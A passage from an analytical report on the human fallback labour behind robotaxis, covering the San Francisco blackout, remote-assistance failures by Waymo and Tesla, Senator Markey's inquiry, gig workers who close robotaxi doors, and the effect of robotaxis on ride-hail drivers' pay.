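The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo knew by 3 p.m. that its own facilities had lost power, but it kept taking passengers for nearly three more hours. In its defence, the cars were coping until about 5 p.m., and Waymo told the hearing that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. But an hour's warning would have prevented some of the worst delays, since the ambulance and the Grant Avenue fire crew both met stuck cars after 5 p.m.

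Koopman's distinction between software and management is less convincing, because the software's requests created the demand that the staff could not meet. Waymo acknowledged this when it wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was adapting them to its current scale. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross without the extra check. The 7,000 successful crossings give his argument some support, but Waymo has not disclosed how many a remote assistant had approved first.

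Waymo has since changed its software and operations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product director Chinmay Jain said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further, created a system for ranking urgent problems and improved its ability to add staff, but it gave no numbers.

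Marking the area is the most promising of these changes because it prevents requests from reaching remote staff. It requires the cars to make more correct decisions without human confirmation, which outsiders cannot check without data on how often assistants told them to wait. It also addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The flooded streets that stopped its cars in November were another example. These events don't show that the blackout fix failed, only that many cars can get stuck at once for other reasons.

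An earthquake would be harder to handle than a blackout because it could disable traffic lights, mobile networks and depots at once. If staff lost their connection to the cars, they could not send the cars information about a blacked-out area. In *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. San Francisco similarly asked the state for emergency plans that match the size of each fleet and joint exercises to test them.

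Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. That was hard to defend while the company was still rewriting its emergency procedures. A blackout was also foreseeable. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning for automated transport, and Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had specifically warned about overwhelmed remote assistants.

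### Firefighters and dispatchers as the fallback

San Francisco's emergency services were already busier than usual, and most of the calls they received were unrelated to robotaxis. The city's 911 operators answered 3,978 calls that day, about 40 per cent more than average, and the fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with the usual 507.

Dispatchers still had to find time to call Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to its first-responder hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline relies on a second shared pool of staff, and the stuck cars that filled the queue for remote assistants filled its queue too.

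SFMTA describes three cases in which Waymo cars directly hindered the fire department:

- At the substation, a Waymo blocked traffic while more crews were on their way, and firefighters had to move it.
- An ambulance left for an address near Natoma and 7th streets at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
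- A Waymo completely blocked Grant Avenue while an additional crew was on its way to a building fire. The first crew had already arrived, four minutes after the alarm. A dispatcher who was on hold with Waymo at 5:45 was still on hold at 5:53.

The city has not reported whether these delays injured anyone or made either fire worse.

When a Waymo is in the way, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's exterior microphone, and a remote worker tries to reposition the car. As a last resort, Waymo can release control so a firefighter can drive the car away. Firefighters therefore meet most of the conditions for a working fallback, but they lack authority over the car, and getting it may depend on reaching a company whose phone line is jammed.

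Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives accepted that first responders should not have this job. Cooper said that the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps", which is narrower than taking responsibility for the blocked streets. He would not commit to connecting Waymo's software to the city's "avoid the area" alerts, as the fire and emergency departments had both recommended.

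The slow hotline should not have surprised Waymo. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Six months later, the mayor was texting again. That approach works only if a city has one large robotaxi company and the mayor has its chief executive's number.

This help costs Waymo nothing, which is why Smith calls it a subsidy. Two and a half hours of a dispatcher's time might come to only a few hundred dollars in wages, but a 40-minute delay to an ambulance could kill someone. Waymo cars also blocked public transit vehicles in all seven transit incidents the city counted, once for 41 minutes. Joseph Augusto, a ride-hail driver, told the CPUC that he had been stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo with "no driver, no quick response". A delay like that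 can cost a driver the next fare.

Firefighters were still doing this work in July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that Mariano Elias of the fire department described engines coming nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the siren but stopped in response. Crews can report a blocked route by scanning a code on the car, but Elias said this worked only some of the time.

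### What the blackout cost Waymo

No regulator appears to have fined Waymo for the blackout. The company lost fares between Saturday evening and Sunday afternoon, paid to retrieve its own cars and suffered a lot of bad publicity.

In January, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) questioned Waymo about the stoppages. In May, while reviewing the company's request to expand in California, CPUC staff asked how Waymo would protect passengers during major disruptions. They approved the expansion on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco blackout as evidence that Waymo cars could block buses and trolleys. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff replied that this was not a valid ground for protest because they could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They said the Department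 of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was responsible for safe operation on public roads, and broader policy belonged in a separate rulemaking.

That answer follows the CPUC's rules, but the blackout mostly harmed people outside the cars, whom a passenger safety plan doesn't protect. The city can see that harm most clearly but has almost no power over the company.

California can act quickly against an operator, evidently without waiting for someone to get hurt. On 11 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the incidents at the Highway 101 construction site involved no injuries or collisions. The construction problem had recurred despite earlier restrictions, which may explain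 why the DMV responded more severely than it did to the blackout.

San Francisco may eventually recover some of its costs. Supervisor Connie Chan, a member of the city's legislature, wants companies to pay a fee when their cars cause a false emergency report or impede a response. Chan called it "a cost recovery fee", so it would presumably reimburse the city without punishing the company, although news coverage described it as a fine. The city attorney was still drafting the proposal in July 2026. A fee based on staff time would be far too small to change how Waymo plans for emergencies, though it would make the company keep count of these incidents.

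### The stoppage in Wuhan

Waymo's cars could apparently still contact their remote staff during the blackout. When many robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, three months later, they may have lost that contact altogether. Caixin Global (2026) reported that vehicles from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, although there were minor collisions.

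Estimates of the number of cars affected range from 80 to a little over 100, out of more than 1,000 that Apollo Go had in the city. A passenger named Lu was stuck for nearly two hours on a ring road while large trucks sped past on both sides. He told City News Service that he could not get through on the car's emergency line (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Another passenger reached customer service within seconds, learned of a network fault, opened the door and walked away. As in San Francisco, public employees stepped in, with traffic police helping to free passengers.

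*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published by ifeng, attributed the stoppage to a lost link with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered the cars' programmed response of stopping where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by September, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. If the explanation is correct, more remote assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not have received their advice.

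Baidu's service was interrupted for much longer than Waymo's. Apollo Go stopped taking passengers throughout Wuhan the next day and returned only in August, in a few outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Waymo resumed service within a day, even though its cars made far more long stops.

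China's response also went further on vehicle design. A mandatory national standard, which reached its final draft in June 2026, would require a vehicle's own system to respond sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, without passing the problem to remote staff. A car that waits indefinitely at a junction for someone to answer would probably not comply.

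## When remote workers give the wrong answer or crash the car

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited because nobody answered them in time. About three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Tesla's remote workers have taken control of robotaxis and crashed them. In nearly all these cases the car had already stopped or got stuck, so the worker did not face the time pressure that makes a takeover at motorway speed so hard.

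### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on an undivided road like this one. A Waymo with nobody inside was approaching from the opposite direction. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from video.

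The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, and there was no crash.

Five human drivers also broke the law that morning. The software's first decision was better than that of the four who had already gone past, but a human's answer reversed it.

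The NTSB has not explained why the assistant said no. Its account is preliminary and gives no probable cause or description of what was on the assistant's screen. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Waymo also judges its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, according to the replies to Senator Markey collected with Interiano's letter. That is normal in a call centre, but an assistant doesn't need to answer quickly when the car is stopped beside a school bus.

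The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated image because of a slow connection, but neither explanation fits well. The assistant was in Michigan, where drivers must also stop for school buses. Waymo's median delay to its American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so an image a fraction of a second old would have shown them too. The image may still have been frozen or badly blurred.

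### Why the car accepted the answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its car is designed to reject unsafe "path suggestions", as it did when a cyclist was about to ride into a proposed path. This safeguard works when the car can detect the danger itself, but it is weakest when the software most needs help. On East Oltorf Street, the car requested help with the signals because its software had not resolved the question, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

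A safer design could require a second assistant to confirm every "No", because passing a loading bus could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily delays the car by perhaps a minute. Suppose the software is unsure about 1,000 buses whose signals are on, and assistants answer correctly 99 per cent of the time. With one assistant per bus, ten cars would pass illegally on average. With two, the average would fall to 0.1 if they made mistakes independently. The real gain would be smaller, since a bad image would mislead both of them.

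Alternatively, the car could wait until its own cameras detected the arms folding or the bus leaving, but some cars would then sit in traffic beside buses that were merely parked.

### The software had its own school-bus fault

A careless assistant cannot explain the whole problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed in December 2025, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo told the regulator that it had updated the software on all of them by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident with the bus on East Oltorf Street.

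Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 school-bus violations and Atlanta's schools six more. In one Austin case, according to the report, a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymos on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo has not disclosed how many of them involved a remote assistant's answer.

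Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) and St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but a car that passes a school bus with no camera may never get a ticket, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

### Tesla's remote drivers

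For most of its robotaxi service's first year, Tesla blacked out the descriptions in its federal crash reports as confidential. It released them in May 2026, and two turned out to describe crashes under remote driving in Austin. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* covers both, along with a third that came later:

- In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
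- In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver ran into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, a car stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. While steering it out, the remote driver took it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

Both Austin cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. This second person did not prevent the crash in either case. A monitor who has just passed a problem to a colleague has good reason to think the colleague is dealing with it. An average takeover takes 2.72 seconds, and a car travelling at 8 mph covers almost 10 metres in that time.

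By late November, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote driver had taken control. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found that in four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. The fifth report does not include a reason for the takeover. Tesla recorded its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. In two, it did not list a remote operator in the driver field, so a search of the federal data by that field would miss them.

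Crash reports only cover collisions, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how risky remote driving is. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often Tesla's staff drive remotely without hitting anything, which Tesla doesn't publish. Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, so about one in nine involved remote driving. Remote driving must make up a far smaller share of the miles, given that Tesla calls it a last resort and caps it at 10 mph, so its crash rate per mile is probably much higher than the software's. But remote drivers only take over cars that are already in trouble, so a fairer comparison would be with a field worker moving the same car from the driver's seat.

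Tesla told Markey that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. Remote driving might have helped San Francisco's firefighters, who had to move Waymos themselves during the blackout.

### Answering a question and steering a car

| | Waymo's assistant in Austin | Tesla's remote drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer one question about a bus | Steer, brake and accelerate |
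| View | Not published | Video, audio and data from the car; one driver missed a stump in the grass |
| Time | The car was stationary, and answers usually take seconds | At least four of the five cars had stopped or were stuck |
| Software's power to refuse | It can reject advice, but acted on this answer | It must grant access and limits the speed, but did not prevent the collisions |
| Result | An illegal pass, with no crash | Five crashes |

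Low speed limited the damage for Tesla more than good judgement did. A car at 9 mph has about 20 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 2 mph, and even 9 mph is slow. Waymo's arrangement doesn't limit the consequences of a mistake in this way, because once the assistant has answered, the software drives on at whatever speed it selects. The speed limit on East Oltorf Street is 35 mph, so an assistant who never touches a control can still contribute to a more serious crash than one that bends a fence.

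Even so, the general case for Waymo's design is strong. The software's collision avoidance keeps working throughout, and nobody has to judge distances from a delayed picture, which experiments have found difficult. Motorhead found no crash in which a remote operator was driving among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. That is largely because neither company drives cars remotely, and a search of crash reports would also miss the Austin bus incident.

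Tesla's letter describes speed and acceleration limits and connection checks for remote driving, but does not mention automatic braking for obstacles. A car that braked for a fence no matter who was steering would remove much of the danger, at least from obstacles its cameras can detect, though they might have missed the stump.

### What Senator Markey found

Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, he got Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, to disclose that some of the company's assistants work abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its findings on 31 March.

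| Company | Where remote staff work | US driving licence | Delay in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Required | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Required | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Held by all but a few staff with disabilities | 300 ms from the car; 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | Required | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Required, for at least three years | Not given |
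| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Not required in the Philippines | 150 ms for US centres; 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Held by all | 333 ms at worst |

These delays cover only transmission, not the time the worker needs to look and answer. Tesla, the only company whose staff may steer, gave no figure.

None of the companies disclosed how often its staff step in, but Motional gave a breakdown by type. Unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. That suggests progress with obstacles, but the percentages don't show the total number of interactions.

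Waymo's published numbers put a rough upper limit on how often remote assistants can help its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the cars drive over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that one of its 70 or so assistants is on duty. If each answer took a minute and assistants never paused, they could answer at most one request every 5.7 miles. If answers took ten seconds, the limit would be about one a mile. The true rate could be far below either figure, so the calculation mainly rules out the idea that people in the Philippines are secretly driving the cars.

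The ratio of 70 assistants to 3,000 cars is also out of date. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) put the fleet at almost 4,000 by June. Waymo has not said publicly whether it still has about 70 people on duty. It told Markey that requests per mile were falling as the software improved and that staffing would change accordingly.

Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said there had been none. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin bus incident and withheld its answer as confidential. Tesla replied on 26 March, after the fence and barricade crashes, and did not answer the question. Both companies may have had commercial reasons for keeping other incidents private, but the public learned of these from the NTSB and from crash reports that Tesla had spent months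 redacting. This failure to disclose is more serious than the missing intervention rates.

### What he argued

Markey's findings are better supported than some of his conclusions. His report calls Waymo's use of overseas staff a "risky practice", and he wants legislation on where assistants work, but none of the failures described here involved a worker abroad. The assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, and all of Tesla's remote drivers are employees in the United States with American licences. Waymo keeps its incident records confidential, so failures involving overseas workers may have happened, but for now the emphasis on location is not based on actual cases.

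His concern about foreign cybersecurity and data-protection law is separate, and would remain even if every assistant in the Philippines answered perfectly. Waymo says it encrypts the connection and that an intruder could not make the car accept an unsafe path. The encryption is reassuring, but the second claim depends on the car's ability to reject instructions, which did not help in Austin.

The report also argues that frequent human help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy, but that depends on the kind of help. A question about a dirty cabin has nothing to do with driving, but a car that cannot tell whether a school bus is loading lacks an ability that every licensed driver must have. The companies should therefore publish how many requests of each type their cars make and how often the answer changed what the car did.

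Other politicians have been less accurate. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines cannot directly control vehicles, but a letter from Rep. Buddy Carter's office refers in its title to "foreign based remote drivers" and suggests that non-Americans may have "directly controlled" vehicles on American streets.

### Pay and working conditions

None of the seven replies gives a rate of pay, and there are no reliable figures from other sources. TechSpot describes the human labour behind such systems as "often low-paid" but gives no figure for Waymo's assistants. CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) describes the Philippine workforce as highly skilled, with backgrounds in vehicle systems and mapping. It relies on sources from the country's outsourcing trade body. Both descriptions could be right, since skilled people can be badly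 paid. Aurora is the only company that mentions bonuses, shares and benefits.

Nothing indicates that any of these workers are paid by the task. Waymo's workers typically have nine-hour shifts, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. They can log out when tired, but Waymo does not say whether they are paid for that time. Tesla's workers spend about seven and a half hours a shift at the controls, for no more than five days in a row. Tesla prefers recruits with ride-hailing or similar experience, so the skill that robotaxis are replacing may qualify some Uber drivers for these jobs.

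The rules on mistakes and fatigue matter more for safety. Waymo imposes "instant decertification" after an error, and the worker must retrain before returning to live requests. May Mobility counsels a worker who handles a session badly and turns the session into a training simulation. It dismisses the worker if the problem continues or is severe. Tesla lets staff stop if they report fatigue, but may dismiss someone it catches working while drowsy. Strict penalties are understandable in this job, but they can also lead people to hide mistakes. Retraining one assistant also doesn't fix a badly worded question that the next assistant will receive.

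The Michigan assistant's employer is not publicly known. Waymo says that vendors oversee its Philippine staff, but it does not specify in its letter whether it employs its American assistants directly. If we ask, as Prassl does, which business controls the work, the answer is probably Waymo in either case, because it writes the prompts, sets the certification tests and decides who may answer.

### The companies' defence, and Waymo's crash record

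The companies all give essentially the same defence, which is that the software drives at all times, remote staff only add context, and the car will reach a safe state if the connection fails. Tesla has to make an exception for remote driving. Aurora says its trucks can pull safely off the freeway on their own if nobody responds. Waymo says its cars can find somewhere to stop if they lose contact, although during the blackout many were evidently still in contact and waited.

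Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance in 2025, including a visit of several days to an operations centre. The auditors confirmed that the work was assistance and not remote driving, and that it followed best practice written by an industry consortium. Aurora says it led the effort to define the terms. The audit predates the Austin bus incident, so it would be useful to know whether the auditors looked at how Waymo words its questions.

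Waymo's best evidence is its crash record. Over their first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This counts against the idea that remote assistance makes the service dangerous overall, because the record includes the effects of every answer the assistants gave, right or wrong. Waymo reported that mileage in February 2026, and it has probably more than doubled since.

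Waymo's record is less informative about deaths alone, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death and 127 million miles would produce only one or two at that rate. It also leaves out illegal manoeuvres that don't end in a crash. A driver with an excellent safety record can still have a dangerous habit around school buses, and parents in Austin would reasonably want that habit fixed before anyone is hurt. Waymo's record also isn't evidence of whether Tesla's remote driving is safe.

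### Headlines and legal consequences

Electrek's headline that a "Tesla remote operator" crashed the car in Houston is accurate about the last few seconds, but it leaves out why the operator was involved. The software had got stuck in a dead end, and Tesla had chosen to let someone steer across ground they could see only through cameras.

Coverage of the school bus incidents has mostly focused on the vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) does so in its headline, but its account of the Austin incident gives the "human operator" in Michigan a prominent place and wrongly puts the car behind the bus. A reader could easily conclude that a person sent the car past the bus. However, the software generated the question, accepted the answer and drove the car, and the regulator is investigating the software.

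Elish expected misplaced blame to fall on visible operators, and remote workers are much less visible than Rafaela Vasquez was. Nobody has published the name of the assistant in Michigan or of any of Tesla's remote drivers, and there is no report that prosecutors charged any of them. That may be more luck than fairness, since nobody died. If a child had died in Austin, investigators could have found the assistant through Waymo's logs, which record every interaction. A Texas prosecutor would have found it harder to reach a worker in the Philippines.

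The official proceedings all target organisations. The parties to the NTSB's investigation are Waymo and the school district, and the NTSB can recommend changes but not punish anyone. NHTSA can press for another recall. Any traffic ticket for passing the bus would go to Waymo, because Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences. If Waymo followed its policy, the assistant lost their certification until they retrained.

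## Gig workers who rescue robotaxis and take the trips robotaxis leave

Remote workers can advise a stranded robotaxi, and Tesla's can steer one, but none of them can shut a door that a passenger left open. Bonos's *When robot taxis get stuck, a secret army of humans* describes a Waymo that stopped on the Sunset Strip in Los Angeles late one night in December 2025, with its lights flashing and a synthetic voice asking for someone to close its right rear door. Don Adkins, who was walking past, thought the door looked shut and nearly ignored the request. He pushed the door closed after a driver stuck behind the car started honking.

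Waymo can't count on passers-by to help its robotaxis, so it pays gig workers and tow-truck operators to do it. Ride-hail drivers provide backup on a much larger scale by carrying passengers at times and in places that robotaxis don't serve. In both cases, the fallback workers earn nothing until a job comes up, and they may have found other work by then.

### What a door is worth

Waymo is running a pilot in Atlanta with the delivery app DoorDash. When an open door stops a car from leaving, the app notifies nearby couriers to close the door, according to the companies' joint statement in 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*. Gioino (2026) describes one offer of $6.25, plus $5 on completion, in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*. Autoblog's *Waymo’s Robotaxis Can’t Close Their Own Doors* adds that the car was 0.7 miles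 away.

An $11.25 payment is good money for a ten-minute job, equivalent to $67.50 an hour before car costs. If travel and parking stretch the job to half an hour, the rate falls to $22.50. Afterward, the courier waits unpaid for the next offer.

In Los Angeles the work goes through Honk, an app that sends jobs to towing companies. Evangelica Cuevas, who owns JJK Towing, told Bonos that she gets about $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow. Her crews don't always receive the car's exact location and can spend ten minutes to an hour looking for it. Waymo replied that its cars have a backup GPS source.

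Suppose a $23 door job involves 20 minutes of driving. The job brings in $46 an hour if the search takes ten minutes, but only $17.25 an hour if the search takes an hour. The firm must pay for fuel, the truck and perhaps an employee out of that money. Cuevas said the rates are not always profitable.

The "secret army" is probably small. Cesar Marenco, another Los Angeles tow operator, does at most three Waymo jobs a week, and Waymo calls door problems "not too common". Its newer vans have doors that can close themselves, though Min, in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*, found no timeline for introducing them. A seat belt could still obstruct a self-closing door. Marenco once had to free one caught in the rear door of a current car.

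### Saying no

DoorDash couriers can decline offers, generally without losing their accounts, but those who accept more get priority for better-paid orders. DoorDash and Waymo don't appear to have said whether declining a Waymo job counts against a courier. It shouldn't, because the job can involve walking into traffic, which couriers didn't agree to when they signed up to deliver food.

Accepting the job but not completing it may be riskier, because DoorDash can remove couriers who abandon too many orders. A passer-by might shut the door first, and the car would be gone when the courier arrived. How the app handles a job that no longer exists would determine whether the courier gets the second $5 or a mark against their record.

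If nobody accepts the job, the car stays where it is until someone else helps. Waymo can offer the job to more workers, raise the pay or send its own crew, but it has not published how long it waits before taking any of these steps.

The San Francisco blackout showed how this arrangement can fail. Jesus Ajuiñiga, who manages Alpha Towing and Recovery, told Bonos that he turned down Waymo's requests that weekend because they paid less than the $250 he normally charges to send a flatbed truck. The top Honk rate in Los Angeles is less than a third of that. Tow trucks were in demand across the city and gridlock slowed every job, so a price that might have attracted a driver on a quieter day was too low. Firefighters had to move Waymos that day and, unlike tow companies, couldn't turn the work down.

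### If the worker gets hurt

If a courier in Atlanta steps into the road to close a Waymo's door and a passing motorist hits him, he can claim against the motorist. But Georgia requires drivers to carry only $25,000 of liability insurance for each person they injure, which a few days in hospital could use up.

An employee could claim workers' compensation for medical bills and part of their lost wages without proving that anyone was at fault, but an independent contractor usually cannot. DoorDash has for several years provided accident insurance for its American couriers, with up to $1 million for medical costs and limited weekly payments. That insurance was designed for injuries during deliveries, and the insurer could argue that work on an empty car is not a delivery. Waymo and DoorDash don't appear to have published separate insurance terms for the pilot, and a courier deciding whether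 to accept a job for $11.25 has no easy way to find out whether they would be covered.

He could also sue Waymo, perhaps arguing that its car stopped in a live lane and that the company sent him there without adequate warning. Waymo would probably answer that he chose when to step into the road. Under Georgia's comparative fault rule, a courier with $100,000 of losses who was 30 per cent to blame could recover $70,000 from the others at fault, but one who was 50 per cent to blame would get nothing.

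California firms must insure the tow operators they employ against injuries at work, but an owner who works alone may have no such cover. Ajuiñiga also worried that he might damage one of the car's expensive sensors and have to pay for it. Waymo could deal with both problems by insuring everyone it summons and agreeing not to bill them for accidental damage. This would cost little if rescues are as rare as Waymo says, and would probably persuade more people to accept the jobs.

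### Human drivers as the reserve fleet

A human driver's job includes closing doors. Koopman told Bonos that a driver must avoid hitting things and also be "captain of the ship". The researcher Leah Kaplan similarly points out in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that people admiring a driverless car easily forget what a human driver does besides driving.

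Uber makes a business case for using human drivers where robotaxis fall short. Uber (2022) offered New Jersey "backup options" for passengers whose trips a robotaxi might struggle with. Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) proposes a "hybrid network", in which human drivers cover bad weather, blackouts, busy periods and places with no robotaxis. Uber expects 8,000 American cities to remain without robotaxis for the foreseeable future. Drivers would also help passengers who cannot get into a car or fold a wheelchair by themselves.

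Much of this reserve work is ordinary. Waymo did not yet serve Los Angeles International Airport in October 2025, and KQED's *How Increase In Driverless Vehicles In Los Angeles Could Impact Rideshare Drivers* (2025) described Oscar Cordero, a full-time driver of nine years, waiting there for customers. Human drivers presumably also gained some long trips when Waymo stopped using American freeways in November 2026.

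Robotaxis have already taken a substantial share of the trips that used to support gig drivers. They accounted for 15 per cent of the value of ride-hail bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix, according to estimates by the data firm YipitData (Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

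### What Gridwise found in Los Angeles

The most detailed figures on drivers' pay come from Gridwise, a company that tracks ride-hail earnings and sells the data. Its latest study compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), published in October, used the study to report that drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

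The table adds results from two earlier rounds, reported in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* and Avedian's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Cut Into Rideshare Trips*. The last row is from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*.

| Period | Los Angeles | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay down 4.7% | San Francisco down 6.9% |
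| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | Trips per hour down nearly 10% | Nationwide down 2.6% |
| Second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | Platforms' share of the fare down 3.3% | Nationwide up 6.9% |

A company can report higher pay per trip while its drivers earn less per hour, because hourly pay also depends on how many trips they make. A driver who makes 10 per cent fewer trips per hour needs 11 per cent more for each one to earn the same. Average gross pay per trip in the United States rose 7.6 per cent to a record $15.78 in the second quarter of 2026 (Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy*). A Los Angeles driver who received that rise but made a tenth fewer trips per hour would still have earned about 3 per cent less per hour.

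"Earning less overall" is harder to interpret. Total earnings fall when drivers cut their hours, and some may have done so because the work no longer paid enough, while others may have found something better.

Gridwise found that drivers in San Francisco earned 16 per cent more per quarter in 2026 than two years earlier, despite the city's many robotaxis. The median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, while the median passenger still paid $16.95. Even if drivers received the whole $1.46 difference, their pay per trip would rise by only about a tenth, so they probably also got larger bonuses or worked longer. Competition from Waymo may have forced the platforms to give up some of what Standing calls rent.

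Uber, however, says drivers' hourly earnings fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2025. Earnings may have recovered since, or the drivers who stayed may be working more hours. If many drivers quit, higher earnings among those who stayed would be weak evidence of how the original group fared.

### Separating robotaxis from everything else

Gridwise acknowledges it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Drivers who use an earnings tracker may also be more serious about the work than the average Uber driver.

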